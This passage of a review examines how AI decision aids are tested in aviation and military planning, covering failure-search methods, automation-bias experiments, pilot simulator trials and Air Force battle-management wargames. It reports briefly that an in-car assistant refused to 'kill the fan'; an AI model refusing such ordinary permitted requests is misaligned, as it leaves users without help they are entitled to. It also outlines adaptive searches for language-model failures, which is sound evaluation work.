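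The search program controls the disturbances, meaning everything in the simulation that is left to chance, such as sensor noise or an unexpected turn. It chooses a disturbance at each time step, watches how the encounter ends, and uses the result to decide which choices to explore next. It earns a reward for reaching a near-collision and pays a penalty for every improbable disturbance. Among all sequences of disturbances x₁ to x_T that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

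log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where each p is the probability of that disturbance in the situation at that moment. The sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the highest sum belongs to the most likely sequence.

One route to a near-collision might need five disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another might need two with a probability of 0.0001 each. The first route has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the second 10⁻⁸, so the search ranks the first higher although it takes more steps. Without the penalty, the program would tend to report cases where another aircraft swerves into the path at the last second. No system can prevent such cases, and engineers learn little from them.

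The search program could not access much of the ACAS X simulator's internal state, so it chose the seeds of the random number generators, which determine the "random" events that follow. The method works with almost any simulator because it doesn't need access to the internal state of the system under test.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. They reported their findings to the ACAS X developers. This comparison would suit language models well, because a developer who changes the weights or the instructions needs to find the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

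Unlike random sampling, this method looks for failures on purpose, so the share of runs that fail can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in service. Even if the search finds no failure, one may still exist.

### Searching for failures in language models

Researchers have run similar searches on language models for several years, mostly outside aviation. *ProbeLLM* (2026) chooses each new question according to how the model did on earlier ones and groups the failures by cause. One of its possible scores is

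U = Σ min(n_k, m)

where n_k is the number of failures found with cause k and m is a cap. With a cap of 5, a hundred failures from one cause are worth 5 points, while five failures from each of four causes are worth 20. The search thus has a reason to move on once it has enough examples of one weakness.

*STELLAR* (2026) searched for failures in NaviQA-II, an AI-enabled assistant already in testing. An expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems judged all the types of failure to be realistic, and two had not come up in earlier tests. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested an in-car assistant based on GPT-5, and an expert from BMW reviewed the results. In one case, a user asked the assistant to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan". It refused, probably because it interpreted "kill" as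 malicious. A pilot in a hurry might well say "kill the engine", which someone writing test questions at a desk may not think of.

These searches vary the question, whereas *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeats one prompt many times to estimate how often the model fails on it. AeroCopilotBench's three runs per task are too few for such an estimate. By the formula behind the rule of three, three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% on that task. About 300 runs without a failure would lower that limit to 1%.

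Unlike Lee and colleagues' method, none of these four methods ranks failures by how likely they are to occur in use. Developers who can read a language model's token probabilities should be able to do part of this calculation. A search could treat each sampled token as a disturbance and look for the most likely way the model skips the standby battery. Modeling the pilot would be harder. Engineers testing ACAS X had models of aircraft motion and sensor noise, but there is no comparable model of how crews word their questions during a fire warning. Developers would have to build one from recordings of pilots using such a system in emergencies.

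## Experiments with pilots in simulators and aircraft

Tests without a crew can measure how often a language model gives wrong advice, but the harm depends on what a crew does with that advice. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to faulty automation, using aids much simpler than a language model. Trials of language models with pilots began only recently, and few have published results.

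### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center distinguished two kinds of error that an automated aid can cause. In an omission error, people miss a problem, such as falling oil pressure, because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. For example, a crew might shut down the engine the aid named when the gauge indicates a problem with the other one.

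Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

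| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one participant with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. On average, participants with the aid underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They still followed it, perhaps because checking its instructions took attention away from the joystick.

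The aid improved the average score, so an airline that compared only the bottom row would buy it. The airline would see the 65% figure only if it looked separately at the events in which the aid was wrong.

### Whether experience, training or accountability helps

Trained pilots might check more carefully than students in a psychology experiment, who have little at stake. In a study reported in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which screens and computers have replaced most of the dials, fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

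When Mosier and colleagues went back through the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, so this doesn't show that an airline can instil the feeling. Imposed accountability made no difference, and a manual that names the pilot as the final authority resembles that kind of accountability.

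Aviation Today (2000) describes a trial in which the automation falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. This trial resembles the oil-pressure example, and the pilots knew how to check the report.

Pilots in the 1998 experiment also tended to remember cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot may therefore sincerely report after a flight that the gauge agreed with the assistant when it did not, so interviews and questionnaires are weak evidence that a crew checked anything.

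Skitka's group tested several remedies on students. Two people working together missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as one person alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Holding students responsible for accuracy or overall performance reduced errors, so accountability worked better than it had with the pilots. The group attributed commission errors partly to people not looking at the other information and partly to people believing the machine over what they saw. Putting the gauge next to the advice on the screen would address only the first cause.

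In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier experiments. They found that people monitor automation poorly when they have to do manual tasks at the same time, as crews do in most emergencies. They also found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with Skitka's result, in which training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it.

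These experiments used aids that issued short messages and could not explain them. A pilot can ask a language model to explain its advice. A bad explanation might expose a mistake, but a plausible one might hide it, as with the model in *AeroCopilotBench* that gave a sensible explanation for leaving a battery armed during an electrical fire. The older studies can't show which happens more often.

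### LISA: short alerts against a voice assistant

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested a language model and their own alerting system, LISA, with 23 volunteer pilots. The pilots flew a single-engine Beech G36 in a desktop simulator, at its maximum weight, from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39 °C because hot, thin air reduces an aircraft's ability to climb.

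One group could speak or type questions to an assistant based on Claude 3 Opus, which could retrieve passages from aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport documents. LISA instead reads the aircraft's speed, position, engine speed and other data, compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and gives short alerts in speech and text without being asked. The pilots knew they were testing one of two systems but not which was the researchers' own.

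In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed. It reached 2,500 revolutions per minute on take-off instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700, and pilots passed only by rejecting the take-off. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that leads uphill into a canyon. Pilots also had to set the flaps correctly and climb to 14,500 feet, and they had two attempts.

| Outcome | Claude-based assistant | LISA |
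|---|---|---|
| Rejected the take-off with a failing engine | 0 of 11 | 80% |
| Reached 14,500 feet in the second scenario | 4 of 11 | All |

Arnold and colleagues do not give the size of the LISA group. It would be 12 if it included all the remaining volunteers, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number. A group of ten would fit, since 80% of ten is eight. Two pilots may have declined to fly, because the results cover only those who chose to.

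If ten pilots used LISA and the two systems were equally helpful, the chance that all eight successes in the first scenario would come from the LISA group is about one in 4,500. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, even with so few pilots.

### Did the model or the interface make the difference?

The two systems differed in several ways at once. LISA had live data, spoke without being asked and kept its messages short. The Claude-based assistant had access to the same documents, but it responded only to questions, and its standing instructions described only the aircraft and the planned departure and arrival airports.

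This probably explains the first scenario. Pilots had no reason to ask about the low engine speed unless they had already noticed it, and by then they hardly needed to ask. All 11 pilots could have taken off even if the language model never made a mistake, so the result is evidence against assistants that wait for questions, whatever technology they use.

In the second scenario, nine of the 11 pilots did not consult the Claude-based assistant. The researchers attribute this to frustration and lost trust after the first flight, and many pilots disliked the assistant's long answers. The other two asked about the flaps, received wrong advice and crashed. Seven of the 11 pilots crashed in total, so two pilots picked at random would both have crashed 38% of the time. The crash count alone is therefore weak evidence about the model.

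The model advised pilots to take off with the flaps slightly extended. Most training aircraft take off better this way, but the G36's 419-page handbook calls for flaps up in these conditions. The model could search the handbook but still applied the general rule. Most of the pilots believed the same rule, so the model's answer removed any doubt they had. Human checking works worst in cases like this, where the pilot and the model are wrong for the same reason.

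Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and a current model might well find the right page. To separate the effect of the model from that of the interface, researchers could connect a language model to the live data, have it issue short alerts, and compare it with the same model when it only answers questions. They would also need a group of pilots with no assistant, which this experiment lacked, so it can't show whether the Claude-based assistant was better or worse than no assistant.

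The test conditions also suited LISA, because its developers built it from accident reports and tested it on scenarios modelled on two real accidents. They did not report how often it gives unnecessary warnings on ordinary flights. Such warnings made NASA's ground-collision system impractical for light aircraft, and pilots who hear a warning before every take-off may start to ignore them.

### The Learjet trial

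Three professional pilots tried Stanford's LeRAAT assistant in a simulator, and its successor has flown in a real aircraft. Schlichting and colleagues had expected language models to be most useful in general aviation, where pilots usually have less training than airline crews, but the flight trial used highly trained pilots. According to Stanford, 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two specially designed scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it.

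The assistant ran on an iPad and searched documents for guidance. The team wanted to measure how it affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of hard-to-interpret failures. FlightGlobal reported in January 2026 that the researchers were still analysing the results, and they do not appear to have published a paper since. The trial shows that pilots can use such a tool in flight, but no published evidence yet shows that it helped them.

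A trial in which 24 pilots each fly in both conditions can detect a fairly large change in workload or diagnosis time, but it provides much less information about rare errors. If each pilot receives one important piece of advice and the model is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 62% chance (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62) that the trial includes no wrong advice, which is the event that matters most for safety.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every pilot one deliberately wrong answer. If 20 of the 24 caught it, the measured catch rate would be 83%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 63% to 95%. Many trials are smaller still. Li's group at Cranfield University worked with four professional pilots to evaluate a design for an assistant that shares tasks during engine failures and pilot incapacitation. A trial of that size can reveal a confusing screen, but it is too small to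 estimate a catch rate.

Test pilots are also unusual users. FlightGlobal calls the 24 "test pilot students", but the school trains experienced aircrew to find fault with new equipment, and they knew this equipment was being tested. A tired airline crew that has used an assistant for a year would probably question it less. If even the test pilots had accepted wrong advice, that would be a serious warning, but good performance by them would be much weaker evidence about other crews.

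Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, told Stanford that he had learned from the flights which information the pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Developers need such questions to build realistic tests, and the flights may supply them where simulations without pilots cannot.

### The JARVIS trial of AIR-DA

The EU-funded JARVIS project is developing digital assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport operators. Its cockpit assistant, AIR-DA, comes from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2025), tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio conversation and helped the pilot keep to the controller's instructions. It also supported decisions in cruise and helped the pilot prepare for landing.

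Nothing published about the trial shows that AIR-DA contains a language model. DLR mentions only "various AI algorithms", and *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, is no more specific. Following radio instructions requires speech recognition, but software simpler than a language model can extract a runway or heading from the transcript. DLR was still evaluating the data in November 2025, so the trial is not yet evidence for or against language models.

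DLR chose its measurements well. It recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload and opinions. Eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at the gauge before accepting advice, which pilots cannot reliably recall.

The results from the repeated situations are harder to interpret. Each pilot flew each of the three situations twice, once with AIR-DA and once without it. On the second flight, the pilot already knows what will happen and has probably already chosen a destination. If half the pilots start with the assistant and half without it, the average benefit of practice cancels out, but pilots still make the second decision with knowledge of the situation. Only the first flight in each situation resembles an emergency that a crew has not seen before, and a comparison limited to those flights has about ten pilots per group.

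DLR also links the study to flights with one pilot for all or part of the journey. Skitka's result with pairs of students suggests that a second person may protect less against wrong advice than airlines assume. A second pilot also shares the work and can take over if the first falls ill, so the result does not show that one pilot is enough.

### What "Authorize" has to involve

CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a flight that Merlin Labs, the maker of Merlin Pilot, gave a reporter in a Cessna Caravan over Rhode Island. Merlin Pilot listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied by radio in a computerised voice. When the test pilot, Matt Diamond, said "Authorize", the aircraft began to turn to its new course. CNN mentions a "natural language processing model", which may or may not be a large language model.

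Diamond was in the loop for the turn but on the loop for the final approach, which the system flew by itself to touchdown, correcting for a crosswind. So "Authorize" describes his control over only certain decisions in the flight.

For the turn, requiring the pilot's approval can catch errors. If the controller says "heading 240" and the system interprets this as "heading 340", a pilot who has heard the radio call needs only a second or two to compare the two numbers. If the system reads its version back, the controller may notice the error too. The pilot can then give the correct heading or take the controls. At 150 knots, the aircraft travels less than 400 metres during a five-second pause, which seldom matters in a routine turn.

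An engine shutdown that the system has prepared for approval is harder to check in every respect.

| What approval needs | The turn | The engine shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Seconds, to compare one heading | Longer, to check the warning, the gauge and each step while flying |
| Independent information | The controller's own words on the radio | The warning and the gauge, if the pilot reads them before the advice |
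| A real alternative | Another heading, or manual flight | The printed checklist, if the crew still practises using it |

Pilots who no longer have to answer the radio may stop listening to it over time, and then know the controller's instruction only from the system. They would still approve the system's output, but would have no independent source to check it against. An airline could keep pilots listening by having them say the heading aloud before the system displays its own, though this would restore some of the work the system was supposed to remove.

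The system also has to be safe when the pilot refuses or doesn't answer. If the aircraft keeps flying straight until the pilot says "Authorize", a delay is harmless over flat land but dangerous when the controller ordered a turn to avoid a mountain. What the system does without an answer needs as much analysis as the action it proposes.

Merlin says it has made hundreds of test flights. Those flights could show whether pilots catch the system's errors if the company had planted wrong headings and counted how many the pilots rejected. Without planted errors, a high approval rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that the pilots aren't paying attention. Whether pilots catch errors will matter more in larger aircraft. Merlin has a contract worth more than $100 million with the US Air Force to bring its system to C-130 cargo planes, and FlightGlobal reports that it has another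 with US Special Operations Command to demonstrate flights of the MC-130J with a reduced crew.

### What the pilots' associations demand

In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the European Cockpit Association (ECA) accept AI as a support tool. They say a system should give the pilot options and "never a fixed outcome", explain how it selected the options, and show its confidence in each. The pilot should choose an option, or none, and start any action, and must be able to override automation that uses an AI system's output. De Vos (2026) reported on the paper in January in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*.

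They also want AI certified to the same standard as other aircraft systems. They consider "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or trace, unsuitable on board aircraft. Read strictly, this excludes today's language models from the cockpit. A pilot who checks a manual page quoted by the model still does not know why the model chose it, although a developer might argue that the quotation makes the answer traceable.

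ECA and IFALPA argue soundly that pilots who are responsible for the outcome need enough understanding and authority to influence it. They add that shared decisions could tempt people to avoid blame instead of choosing the best outcome. They also reject campaigns to build trust in AI, and want pilots to trust a system only as much as its known limits justify. The automation bias experiments complicate that demand, because Skitka's students underrated their automated aid and still followed it too often.

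The rule on options is more doubtful. Merlin's turn appears to break it by offering only one action, but a controller's instruction normally has one correct response. LISA also gave single, direct warnings, and pilots using it did far better than those who could discuss the flight with a language model. Existing collision-avoidance systems give one instruction because there is no time to compare several.

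A list of options makes more sense for a diversion, where the choice depends on fuel, weather and passengers. The list gives the pilot a reason to compare airports, but it may leave out the best one. Neither LISA's developers nor Merlin has used planted errors to compare a single recommendation with a list, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

The associations represent pilots whose jobs may depend on the answer, especially if airlines move to single-pilot flights. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, told CNN that the most important safety feature on any airline flight will always be two well-trained, rested pilots. The companies promoting the systems have at least as strong a commercial interest.

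### The developers' case for faster information

Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, argues that human error causes many accidents despite intensive training, and that giving pilots the right information quickly could significantly improve safety. His doctoral student Marc Schlichting points out that a pilot who sees a warning light normally has to search through checklists and manuals by hand, while the assistant can search them within seconds. A crew that is losing fuel or hydraulic pressure may have fewer options by the time it finds the right page.

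Matthew George, Merlin's chief executive, told CNN that human error causes 80% of aviation accidents. Other estimates are somewhat lower. Even a correct figure would count every accident involving a mistake, whether or not a faster search would have prevented it, and would leave out emergencies that crews resolved safely.

The LISA experiment gives reason to doubt the value of faster search. Its pilots had unlimited time before the flight to read the handbook, search the web and even ask an ordinary version of Claude, yet all those without LISA tried to take off with a failing engine. They did not know that anything was wrong, and a faster search would not have alerted them. Search should help more in the situation Schlichting describes, where a warning light has already alerted the pilot to a problem.

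Whether faster information saves lives depends on both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. Suppose crews mishandle 5% of a certain kind of emergency without an assistant and 3% when they receive right advice. The assistant is wrong 2% of the time. Pilots follow 60% of the wrong advice, close to the 65% in Skitka's experiment, and then always mishandle the emergency. When they reject it, they do as well as they would without help. The share of mishandled emergencies is then

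0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 5%) ≈ 4.2%

This is below 5%, so the assistant improves safety despite its errors. But if correct advice lowers the share only to 4%, the total becomes about 5.2%, and crews would be safer without the assistant. These numbers are invented, and the published trials don't yet provide real ones. To receive EASA's proposed credit for a net safety benefit, a developer would have to measure both effects.

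Murdock, a portable pilot assistant from the Californian start-up Beacon AI, made five flights on three operational KC-46A tankers in August and September, according to Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026). It takes data from the avionics and informs the crew without controlling the aircraft. Beacon AI's chief executive, Matt Cox, argues for giving such a system to real crews on real missions and expanding it as experience supports this. The article does not mention a language model or any measured effect on the crews.

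The flights totaled 20 hours. Even if nothing went wrong, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 0.15 per hour, so the hours alone are very weak evidence of safety. Gradual use could still show whether crews check less as a new tool becomes familiar, which short trials can't. Beacon AI and the Air Force would have to record what the assistant displayed, what the crew looked at and what the crew did, then repeat this with the same people months later. They would also need to keep planting wrong advice in simulator sessions, because a reliable assistant makes few real errors for crews to catch.

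## Experiments with military planners and battle managers

Battle managers usually have minutes to decide, rather than the seconds pilots have, but a battle plan is harder to check than a heading or an engine shutdown. It combines aircraft, weapons, sensors, fuel and timing, and one unsuitable part can make the whole plan fail. The US Air Force has tested AI tools for battle managers since April 2025 in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

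DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Each of the first rounds dealt with one kind of decision. Battle managers work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools while software companies watch. The companies then write a program for that kind of decision within two weeks, try it on similar scenarios and adjust it based on the battle managers' comments.

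This is a quick way to find out whether software could help, but the comparison favours the software. The battle managers do the run without tools first, so they have already practised when they use the tools. The developers also tune their programs to the kind of scenario the Air Force will score.

### DASH 1: possible actions

In April 2025, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools to help US and Canadian battle managers determine which actions, from attack to rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for an object in the battle. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that people using the tools took, on average, a seventh as long to decide as people without them. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced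 three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

If that phrase refers to the error rate, the software also produced about three times as many invalid solutions. For example, people alone might give ten solutions, two of them invalid. Software with the same error rate and three times as many valid solutions would give 24 valid solutions and six invalid ones that someone has to find.

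### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

The second round, in July 2025, covered choosing the best available weapon for a target, along with any supporting aircraft and data links. Six companies and the Air Force's own programmers took part. According to *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* by DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, the software read each tasking order and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons. One battle manager said the same process had taken about ten minutes without the software.

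Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance". One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to over 90%.

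A few days after that release, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the series, gave reporters a more cautious account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him saying that the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy.

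Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A battle manager would have considered the weather without being told to. The Air Force can add weather to the data, but experienced people will consider other things that they don't think to write down.

Both accounts of DASH 2 can be true, because software can be as accurate as people and still produce many unusable plans. Of 6,000 plans, 1,800 would be invalid at 70% validity and 600 at 90%. The Air Force has not published the human error rate for DASH 2.

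The battle managers were also not well prepared to find such errors. The scenarios included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it could suggest options he would not have thought of, but he was also least able to check those options.

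### Who reads 6,000 plans?

At one minute per plan, a person would need 100 hours to read 6,000 plans. With 20 problems in an hour, the battle manager has three minutes per problem to choose from about 300 plans. That is enough time to read three plans, or 1%, and the software's ranking determines which three.

Checking also uses up much of the time the software saves. The table starts from General Claude's figures of eight seconds for the software and 16 minutes for human staff. The last row uses the 300 plans per problem instead of his ten.

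| Plans checked, at one minute each | Total time | Compared with 16 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| 1 | 1 minute 8 seconds | 14 times faster |
| 3 | 3 minutes 8 seconds | 5 times faster |
| 10 | 10 minutes 8 seconds | 1.6 times faster |
| 300 | 5 hours | 19 times slower |

One minute to check each plan is an assumption, and it may be too short to find a subtle error. At two minutes per plan, checking all ten would take longer than planning by hand.

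Nobody needs to read every plan if the ranking is good, but a ranking that ignores clouds may put several plans with the same flaw at the top. If 30% of plans are invalid and their errors are independent, all three plans that the battle manager reads are invalid in 0.3³ ≈ 2.7% of cases. If the plans for each problem are either all valid or all invalid, the figure is 30%.

A battle manager who picks one of the three is formally in the loop. Whether this amounts to meaningful human control depends largely on who chose the ranking criteria and how well they tested them. Testers could draw a random sample of the discarded plans and have experts compare them with the top-ranked plans. The Air Force has not published such a comparison.

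### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

The third round, in September 2025, required whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and the Air Force's programmers worked with American, Canadian and British operators.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which the U.S. Air Force released on 5 January 2026, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director. The tools generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

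The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% appears to cover all the human planners. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, their average or the best human team's score. Luck also matters more when the best of seven tools is picked. A score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans. If each of the seven tools produced 29 plans and had a true rate of 90%, the chance that at least one would score 97% or better is about 79%. A repeat experiment might therefore give a lower figure. But luck on this scale could not raise a tool's score from 48% to 97%, so the best tool very probably outperformed the people by the standard the Air Force used.

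That standard is unclear. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* states only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The Air Force has not named the judges, published their criteria or disclosed whether they knew which plans came from software. Nobody carried out the plans for real, so "viable" is a matter of judgment. Judges who know whether a person or software wrote a plan may grade it more leniently or more harshly.

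Ohlund described the conditions to Breaking Defense. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but the company with the 97% tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written parts for its software before the run. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

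These conditions are partly defensible, because real battles also bring stress and unfamiliar problems. Ohlund points out that people forgot or misremembered the briefing, whereas "the computer does not forget", an advantage that would remain in war. But wartime data would also be late, incomplete and badly formatted, and the best tool wasn't tested on such data. A fairer comparison would give officers trained in joint operations the same prepared data, then test both groups again with some of the data missing.

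### Were the DASH tools language models?

The Air Force has not disclosed which of the tools, if any, were language models. Henley mentions LLMs as a source of hallucinations and reports that the developers designed their tools to reduce this risk. Conventional search and optimisation software can also generate and rank thousands of combinations of aircraft and weapons, so the 97% figure is not evidence that a language model can plan a battle.

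Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. The release defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would seem to include the 3% of the best tool's plans that failed. He presumably meant something narrower, such as invented aircraft. DASH 3 does not show whether the tools had stopped making the error in General Claude's example, because the simulation could not fully include weather and people added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

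The results also do not include how often operators accepted an invalid plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said that they increased her trust in the system. Such a plan is a good start if the planner finds its flaws. People who produced valid plans less than half the time might miss them, although flaws can be easier to recognise in someone else's plan than to avoid in one's own. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

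### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One company's software recommended what to do about a target, another's matched weapons to that action, and a third's turned the result into a full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that Space Force personnel joined the operators, and that a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

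If each of the three stages is right 90% of the time, independently, the whole chain is right only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. A later stage may also hide an earlier mistake. For example, if the first tool recommends attacking something the crew should only watch, the other two can still produce a workable attack plan, and judges who score only whether the plan would work might pass it.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the tool, though by then the team had also had a week's practice. The release contains no figures on validity. It describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who gave immediate feedback to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but people who helped shape a tool are not independent judges of it. Ohlund told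 DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions.

The most recent round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force). A Space Force officer led the crew, and new software showed developers and operators measurements of the decision process after each trial. Henley quotes the research laboratory's lead scientist for DASH as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up operators' mental capacity, but does not give the measurements or any error rate.

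Ohlund wants later experiments to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but harder to score, because competent judges may disagree about which plans are valid. The Air Force intends to move tools to classified networks once it has validated them in these experiments. It has not published the standard a tool must meet, such as a maximum share of invalid plans.

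### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested versions of GPT-4, an old language model, as a planner. They gave the model short extracts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of all units on both sides, and asked it to plan an attack across a river with four bridges. The model wrote one order for each of 16 friendly units, and a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II simulated the battle against 17 enemy units.

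A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost or driven back over a bridge. For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and ran each ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs provide little more information than running each plan once.

Without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. The best version, which included human feedback, came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. The model lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI systems did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that it lost more because it gave all its orders at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle. The conditions in this experiment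 favoured the human, unlike those in DASH 3.

Losing one friendly unit to destroy one enemy unit also leaves the score unchanged, but a commander might consider it a terrible exchange. Most enemy units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired at whatever came into range, so the plans never faced an enemy that adapted.

Every plan received the same two instructions as human feedback. The first was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scout unit to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces between two enemy artillery units. Scores rose and varied less with this feedback, which shows that the model could follow corrections. Nobody had to find a fault in an unfamiliar plan, so the experiment didn't test whether a commander would notice what needs correcting.

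### A language model and four Brazilian analysts

A more recent study used serving military personnel, though for intelligence work instead of combat planning. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance images. The assistant runs offline on a laptop and retrieves passages from a military manual.

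Two officers and two enlisted analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test with the manual open. Three of them got every question right and the fourth got eight. The assistant, using the language model Qwen2.5 14B, also got eight. This equals the lowest human score and is below the human average of 9.5, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

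The assistant finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When it also had to write a justification of two to four lines, it again got eight right but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. It therefore lost most of its speed advantage when it gave analysts a justification to check. A faster computer would shorten both times, because the model was too large for the laptop's graphics memory.

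The analysts in this study have not yet used the assistant. They wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, which suggests that they would welcome help. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same people repeat the task with the assistant and measure their workload and trust.

### Does experience with AI protect against automation bias?

Flight crews and students have followed wrong automated advice in simulators, and people making national security decisions may do the same. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a survey experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them a suggestion, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answer.

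People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how competent the researchers said the aid was.

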